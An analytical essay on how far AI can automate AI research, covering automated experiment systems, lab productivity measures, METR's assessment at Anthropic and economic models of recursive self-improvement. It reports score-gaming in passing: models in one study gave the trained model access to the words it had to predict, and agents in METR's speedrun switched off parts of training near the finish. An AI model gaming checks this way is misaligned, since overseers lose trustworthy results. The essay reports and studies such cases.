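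Ball imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for small improvements to existing methods and 200 look for new ones. Agents could let the 800 try far more improvements. They could also help the 200 test their ideas faster, but Ball thought models often failed completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), writing that he had reluctantly come to believe AI research would be automated from end to end.

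### Are the experiments really just code?

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested whether AI can run such experiments without help. They built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a batch of ideas in plain English.
2. A model turns each idea into changes to an existing program. It drafts ten versions in parallel and can revise each one twice if the changes don't fit the program.
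3. A scheduler finds free chips and runs the new programs at the same time.
4. The system returns a score for each idea, and the model uses the scores to propose the next batch.

The team asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy, and a better way to teach mathematics to a model that had already gone through its basic training. On the first task, about 90 per cent of the ideas from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 led to an experiment that ran and gave a valid result, without the need for a robot or technician.

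This supports the first premise well, but people had already chosen the problems, written the starting programs and decided how to measure success. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about the rest of the job. They all expected automation over the next five years to focus on tasks such as coding and debugging, and thought that forming hypotheses and interpreting results would be harder to automate. High-level planning took relatively little of their time, but bad planning could make a project fail. They were also unsure how easily AI could take over organising a training run across many chips, since much of the knowledge needed isn't in the data that models learn from.

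### Ten hours or two weeks

Suppose a researcher spends eight hours planning an experiment, writing the code and studying the result, and a computer takes two hours to run the experiment, so the whole cycle takes ten hours. If AI makes the human part ten times faster, that part takes 0.8 hours and the cycle takes 2.8, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast.

A biologist might spend the same eight hours on an experiment but then wait two weeks for cells to grow, so the cycle takes 344 hours. The same help from AI reduces it to 336.8 hours, a speed-up of only about 1.02 times.

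The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The share that stays the same is 1 − p, and p/s is the time the accelerated part takes after the speedup. In the computer experiment, p is 0.8 and s is 10, so the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up part of it.

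AI research also has slow experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. The table adds a 90-day run, again with eight hours of human work. The last column gives the speed-up if the human work took no time.

| Experiment | Waiting time | Cycle before (hours) | Cycle after (hours) | Speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI experiment | 2 hours | 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
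| Cell experiment | 2 weeks | 344 | 336.8 | 1.021 | 1.024 |
| Large training run | 90 days | 2,168 | 2,160.8 | 1.003 | 1.004 |

A real training run takes far more than eight hours of human work, so the last row exaggerates the problem. But it shows that AI research is fast only when researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to work mostly that way and do only a few large runs a year. They could also use part of any gain in efficiency to make those runs shorter. Chan and colleagues mention the option of training an existing model further instead of starting again, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

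The formula depends on the share of time, not the share of tasks. Waiting for a regulator's approval may be one task out of a hundred and still take up most of the time, which is why Karnofsky's last 1 per cent could matter so much.

The calculation understates how much AI could help biology, because experiments can run in parallel. If AI lets the biologist plan ten experiments in the time that one used to take, and the laboratory has enough incubators, it will have ten results instead of one after two weeks, even though each cycle is hardly any shorter. Molecule.one benefited a lot from running experiments in parallel when its robots ran thousands of reactions per round.

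Parallel experiments are less useful when the choice of one experiment depends on the result of another. Si and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which did significantly better when it proposed 240 ideas in three rounds of 80, and was given the earlier scores before each new round, than when it proposed 240 ideas without any feedback. So a larger laboratory can't fully make up for slow cycles. Each training experiment in the search took 25 minutes, so with enough chips, ten rounds of training could fit into little more than four hours, while ten rounds of the cell experiment would take at least 20 weeks.

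### Learning from the scores

Training on the scores could also make AI better at research, just as similar training has improved models at mathematics and coding. In this training, called reinforcement learning, developers let a model make many attempts, check each one automatically, and adjust the model so that successful attempts become more likely. Chan and colleagues point out that in fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from real-world results that are slower to obtain, less reliable or more expensive.

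Si and colleagues trained an openly available model with reinforcement learning, using the scores from their experiments as the reward. The average idea got better, but the best idea did not. The model learned to repeat a few simple ideas that were easy to code, and it spent less time thinking before answering. This is a serious weakness because a research team usually benefits more from one very good idea than from many acceptable ones.

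An evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model that proposes ideas, worked better. The model receives earlier ideas with their scores, then either combines the best ones or proposes a new one. The table shows the best result after up to ten rounds.

| | Mathematics problems solved (%) | Time to train the small language model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0 | 35.9 |
| Best method from the AI search | 69.4 | 19.7 |
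| Best human method | 68.8 | 2.1 |

The near-tie on the mathematics task is less impressive than it looks because the human result came from a student in a graduate class at Stanford. On the training task, the search competed with a public leaderboard of expert solutions and was more than nine times slower than the best of them. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two models soon stopped improving. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

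A score can also be misleading. Several times during early development, models altered the small language model in a way that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to change the test to prevent this. Experiments on cells can also give false results, but those results don't come from a system that is optimizing for a score.

Even a score obtained without cheating may not measure what researchers care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, warns that AI researchers face ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Many experiments in AI research can be scored quickly, but this is less true of the decisions that depend on them.

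### What AI companies know about their own work

AI companies have detailed records of their own research, including code, discussions and the results of failed experiments. They also employ people who can tell whether an agent has done the work well. To automate biology to the same degree, they would need similar records from biology laboratories, and Mestre's dispute with Anthropic has given biologists a reason not to share them.

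Aschenbrenner thinks an AI company could train a model on millions of past results to predict how new experiments will turn out. An intern at a leading AI company told him that a supervisor, drawing on years of earlier experiments, often said there was no need to run the ones the intern suggested because the results were predictable. There is some evidence that models can make such predictions. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

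It is hard to say how large this advantage is. Companies don't publish most of their records, so outsiders can't compare a model trained on them with one trained only on published papers.

### The motive

The 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* claims that every company seriously trying to win the AI race is working to automate one job, AI research. Until that job is automated, it argues, other abilities are useful mainly for raising money or attracting staff. The essay uses this to explain why the only competent agents at the time were coding agents.

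Amdahl's law suggests that the motive to automate research gets stronger as automation progresses. If AI speeds up half of a research cycle tenfold, the whole cycle becomes 1.8 times as fast. If AI already speeds up 90 per cent of the cycle tenfold, doing the same for the remaining 10 per cent raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 10. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that competition will therefore push companies to remove the remaining human steps. They cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions are idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for a person. Removing people wouldn't necessarily make research five times as fast, since some sessions may be waiting for an answer that nobody urgently needs.

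Commercial motives may instead favour automating ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that AI companies can earn more from this than from automating research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research and development labour. The essay estimates that research funded by private companies added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, while output per worker grew by 1.9 per cent a year. Other companies also get many of the benefits of research without paying for it.

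This is a good argument about where most of AI's economic value will come from, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what AI companies will do first. A company that builds better models faster than its rivals can sell them for every kind of work, so it may automate its own research to win that larger market. AI companies can both use coding agents internally and sell them to other software developers, so the early success of these agents is weak evidence that automating AI research was the main goal.

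### Is AI research any easier than other computer work?

In a survey that Owen cites, AI researchers disagreed widely about when AI could do all their tasks, but tended to agree that AI research was among the harder occupations to automate fully. They may have overestimated the difficulty because they know their own job in more detail than other people's.

Epoch AI argues that automation would reach a large part of the workforce before it fully took over research. In its view, researchers must work with colleagues, use many different programs and keep complicated projects going for a long time. An AI model that can do all this should also be able to do many jobs that are more routine, such as those of IT professionals and estate agents.

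To support this, the essay reviews 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. By its assessment, only six require only abstract reasoning, and just one of those is among the five most important. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. AI researchers do nothing similar, so this part of the evidence supports the view that AI research will be easier to automate than medicine. The points about long projects and working with colleagues apply to both fields.

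The objection is strongest for research taste. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended research by themselves. Good performance on tasks with a clear score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent handles a vague question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several tests of AI's research skills, but they mostly cover engineering and replicating published papers. Developers can train models on tasks like these much more easily than on choosing a research direction.

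Ball replies that agents may not need good taste to change the field, because a researcher with excellent ideas could use many automated junior researchers to test many variations of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also accepts that companies may be able to automate AI research without agents that can handle open-ended tasks. This is plausible for the work of the 800 people in Ball's imaginary company who look for small improvements. But Ball expects people to keep arguing over which projects get computing power, and he thinks those arguments will be much harder to automate than coding.

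Companies could also automate AI research first even if it is as difficult as other computer-based work, because they are trying harder to automate it and have better data. The order would then depend mainly on effort and data rather than on fast experiments. Even if Epoch AI is right that many ordinary jobs will be automated before AI research, AI research could still come before biology and chemistry.

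How soon AI transforms a field also depends on what "transform" means. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) describes four stages: models gain an ability, companies build products around it, some people start using those products, and organisations change how they work. According to the essay, the last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering. AI companies may get through it faster than most organisations because they build the tools and don't have to wait for customers to adopt them. They already use AI to write most of their code, but that alone doesn't show that they have reorganised their research around it.

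### From small models to large ones

The speed of AI research depends on experiments with small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. For example, the evolutionary search's best method for the mathematics task was a simpler version of a standard training method, without two of the usual safeguards against large changes. Si and colleagues say only that this worked better in their experiment. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the best models are much larger.

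Researchers deal with this problem by training several small models of different sizes, working out how performance changes with size, and extending the trend to predict how a large model will perform. These trends, called scaling laws, have worked well enough for companies to base expensive decisions on them. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make such predictions much more accurate. He also points out that researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on only eight chips in a few days.

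But one of his examples of a simple breakthrough is the correction of a mistake in a scaling law. Researchers published the original law in 2020 and the correction in 2022, so even skilled people can extrapolate wrongly for some time. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether experiments will need to grow along with the best models. If they do, computing power could limit progress much more than the ten-hour cycle suggests.

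This objection weakens the case for AI research, but biology has a worse version of the same problem. A drug that works on cells in a dish often fails in patients, and a large clinical trial takes years. An AI company can check a promising result on a full-sized model within months.

### Mathematics may come first

Mathematics satisfies several of the premises at least as well as AI research does. It needs no laboratory, and Lean can check a formal proof more reliably than a small training experiment can predict a large model's performance. Developers can also use these checks to train models. AI's most important results so far are in mathematics.

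*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicted in September that developers would run agents over whole fields, starting with the most suitable ones. Before releasing a new model, a company could give it the same budget for each of a hundred fields and ask for important progress. In some fields, the results might exceed a year of published papers. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts a few weeks later came close to this.

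If a field counts as transformed once AI produces a large share of its new results, there is a good case that mathematics will be first. The case for AI research is stronger when it is compared only with other fields that depend on experiments. AI research also has an advantage over mathematics, because a better training method can improve the models that do the next round of research, while a new theorem rarely makes the next model better at proving theorems. This is Karnofsky's loop, and in AI research agents can already run many of the experiments themselves.

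The loop could also change AI models faster than companies can assess the changes, just as AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can assess them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that developers may struggle to evaluate one set of changes before agents use the improved models to make the next.

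## How much AI research does AI do today?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. This doesn't mean that Claude does 80 per cent of Anthropic's research, because researchers can write a lot of code without learning anything. Agents' success rate on the tasks people give them is more informative. The most important figure, and the hardest to measure, is how much faster AI models improve because of the agents' work.

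Most of the figures on how much research AI agents do, and how often they succeed, come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the same kind of agents. Tests by researchers outside the companies have had less impressive results.

### Code and working hours

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80 per cent figure covers only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

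Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. Amdahl's law gives a rough limit. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and discussion as before. Even if coding took no time at all, they could produce only twice as much code. To produce eight times as much, they must have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding before. More likely, they now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

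In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would have spent that long on those errors, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of labour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' working time. In mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time whether or not the agent achieved anything, for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI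 began counting in January 2025, but the company notes that it had much more computing power by then.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs. One team used to hold sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but stopped because so few people came.

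High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. This is only limited evidence that AI does little of the planning, because a plan takes few words even when it determines months of work. But OpenAI also says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's part in the whole research process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index that uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its main levels:

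- At AL0, AI is not involved.
- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works without people. It finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution.

Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It rated more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

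Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The records could also distort the result, because an agent leaves a complete log of its work, while a researcher who has an idea on the way to work may write down only the conclusion.

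The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent figure, because the same kind of error would affect both months. But a task Claude leads may be routine. The index measures who did the work, so Anthropic would need a different measure to find out how much each task contributed to a better model.

### Tasks with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

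The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this task, because they all started from the same code. But the 52 depends on how inefficient that code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with people is also limited, because it doesn't show what a researcher could achieve in a month.

The company gave its agents more freedom in a project on AI safety that it published in April 2026. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of a performance gap the agents closed:

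gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week, while Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. On the scale in the example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 points and the agents 79.4.

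However, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The agents' computing cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a company could still find them cheap. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A method that works only on small models may be of little use to an AI company.

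Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, with access to how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025.

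Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of these. Claude can therefore help a researcher who is making a bad decision, but a researcher who always followed its advice would also abandon many good ones.

OpenAI studied real tasks that its researchers gave to agents, using an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

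OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system could meet this definition even if people had to intervene often. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

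### Tests outside the companies

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), removed much of the help that agents get inside companies. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to investigate each question and write a paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

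Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge work harshly when they have already answered the question themselves. But the agents succeeded at the engineering, which suggests that they failed at something else, such as deciding which experiments would support a convincing conclusion.

The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from the hypothesis to the finished text. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers gave one an average score above the bar for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference does. Sakana's staff had also chosen the three papers from a larger number, and thought none of them was good enough for the main conference.

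A paper's acceptance is a poor measure of the work's value. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to try to estimate the value of agents' research. This is the public competition in which experts far outdid Si and colleagues' AI search. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To compare people with agents, METR interviewed two of the most active competitors and separately used an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1 per cent gain in speed. At $150 an hour, this comes to roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent, including time spent on ideas that failed. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

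Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 per cent faster.

Agents outperformed people only when budgets were small. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the amount of spending at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the agent achieves more for the same money. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, while METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the competition.

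The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He liked one clever optimisation from GPT-5.5 but described most of the others as adjustments to settings. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

METR did not test the models released in the summer of 2026, and it measured only agents working alone. Inside AI companies, people usually work with agents and can stop them from wasting money on a bad idea. METR thinks the combination should do better than either alone, but its own earlier research found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

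### Are Anthropic's models improving faster?

Finding out what agents contribute inside a company requires data that outsiders don't normally see. Anthropic gave METR access to such data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

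The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

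Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress, though Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

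METR estimates that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in progress, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Other causes could have contributed, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

The 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, not of all current progress. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. The acceleration is the extra unit, and AI's increased contribution accounts for 0.8 of it. That is 40 per cent of current progress, on top of whatever AI contributed before. AI did not produce this 40 per cent alone. Staff told METR that agents mainly help people work faster, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important.

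Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. In informal October polls, people who used the best internal model gave an average answer of around 12 times. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

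In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier evidence that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them.

Even if the staff were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI made 55 per cent of the process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. The two figures also have different baselines. Staff compared their work with what they would do without AI, while METR compared the company's progress with a period when researchers already used some AI.

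METR's finding is the best available evidence on AI's effect on progress, but it has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the models' improvement at harder work. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The result also covers only one company.

Outsiders can't check much of the analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees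 with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research, and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. The result also surprised some METR staff, according to Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

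### Taking the easy gains first

Agents made Anthropic's training code 52 times as fast but improved the NanoGPT speedrun by 1.5 per cent at most. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People pick slowly but can reach every apple. A robot, which stands for AI agents, picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, so running it for longer achieves nothing once those are bare.

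In the simplest version of their model, the share of apples still on the tree is:

λe^(−aA − hH) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach. A is the amount spent on agents and H the amount spent on people, while a and h are the rates at which agents and people find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, which only people can pick, so A doesn't appear in it.

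In a hypothetical case, a program has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them. For the same money, agents search ten times as fast as people (a is 0.5 and h is 0.05 per $1,000). The table shows how many improvements agents and people would each find working alone.

| Amount spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16 | 5 |
| $5,000 | 37 | 22 |
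| $10,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 63 |

The agents' expenditure horizon is therefore just over $10,000. With $20,000 to spend, the best plan is to spend about $3,600 on agents and the rest on people. Together, the agents and people would find 71 improvements. A company can gain a lot from agents this way and still need its researchers.

The size of the speedup also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's training code had plenty of easy improvements left, so a better model could make it many times faster. In the speedrun, people had already made dozens of improvements before METR's agents began, and a few of the recent ones had involved AI. The two results are therefore a better measure of how much easy work remained than of the models' ability.

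One of people's best contributions to the speedrun was Muon, a new training method that came from original research and reduced the training time by 21 per cent. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two earlier improvements by AI systems made existing code more efficient and gained 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, one by replacing slow loops with faster library functions and the other by combining two operations on the chip.

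Easy gains can still be worth having. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, let an AI agent work on his own model-training code for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that together made training about 11 per cent more efficient. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Google reports that its AlphaEvolve system found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

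The model also explains why 3.1 agent-workdays are worth less than 3.1 days of human work. A second agent with the same abilities searches the same branches as the first. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could make improvements worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month. Running the agent twice would not double either figure.

How much this limit matters depends on how many improvements agents can already make. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can already make a large share of the possible improvements. Cunningham and Shetty think that share varies by kind of AI research. They expect agents to do well at improving the prompts and software around a model, because each attempt is cheap. They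 expect less in pre-training, the main stage of training, where finding out whether a change works at full scale takes long, expensive runs.

The model fits METR's measurements at Anthropic less well. It predicts a jump in progress each time a better agent arrives, followed by a return to the old pace once the easy gains are gone. METR found that progress had been about twice as fast over a whole year. Cunningham and Shetty point out that companies release new AI models so often that the jumps could merge into a steady rise. But the model also leaves out the help that agents give to people, which Anthropic's staff described as the main source of the speed-up. Researchers who work faster with AI can keep doing so after the easy gains are gone, whereas autonomous agents would need a better AI model to make the harder ones.

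## Would AI that improves AI research speed itself up?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether progress will keep speeding up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that it would once a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

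The conclusion also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Each new machine may be better than the last at designing machines, but if the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, each generation will take longer to arrive than the one before, even though people do none of the work. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

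### The feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this question into a condition that researchers could in principle measure. Their basic model is a loop:

1. Higher algorithmic efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips.
2. A more capable model produces more research.
3. More research leads to improvements that raise efficiency again.

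The model holds the number of people and the amount of computing power fixed. Otherwise progress could speed up simply because the company had hired more people or bought more chips.

An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 0.5. To get the strength of a chain of effects, one multiplies the elasticities along it. The total elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency is:

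E = d + a × b

Here, a is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and b is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to capability. The direct effect, d, is how past progress affects new improvements when AI's help stays the same. It can be low because researchers find the easy improvements first, or high because they can build on earlier ones. With d at 0.6, a at 0.5 and b at 0.8, E is 1.

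Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if E is above 1. Suppose efficiency is 100 and research adds 10 a month, which is 10 per cent. Once efficiency reaches 200, research has to add 20 a month to keep growth at 10 per cent. If E is 0.8, it adds only 17.4, and growth falls to 8.7 per cent. If E is 1.2, it adds 23, and growth rises to 11.5 per cent. In general, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E−1).

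The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months.

| E | First (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

If E stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so E would have to fall at some point.

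Full automation doesn't guarantee that the condition is met. If AI did all the research but E was 0.8, progress would slow down from whatever pace it had reached. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that d is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have kept up their progress by putting more and more effort into research. In AI, the loop through capability would have to make up the difference.

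### Fifteen per cent or nine

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is how much efficiency rises, in the long run, for each 1 per cent of extra research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the supply of chips, so they put this at about 1.
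- The effect of efficiency on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold, or by 15 points when it grows tenfold. They assume that better efficiency has the same effect as more compute.
- The effect of capability on research effort is almost unknown.

With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, the unknown factor has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Gaining a point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency, which takes about 15 per cent more research effort, so a model that is one point better has to supply at least that much extra effort to gain the next point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research at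 least 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity since coding agents arrived. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. For the later model, they use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey. When the earlier model was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A 9 per cent increase compounded 16 times gives a factor of about four. At 15 per cent per point, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

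The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average for the period, because staff very likely overestimated their gains and research as a whole speeds up less than the people doing it do. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. However, recent points may have added more than earlier ones, and the authors think the effect is growing.

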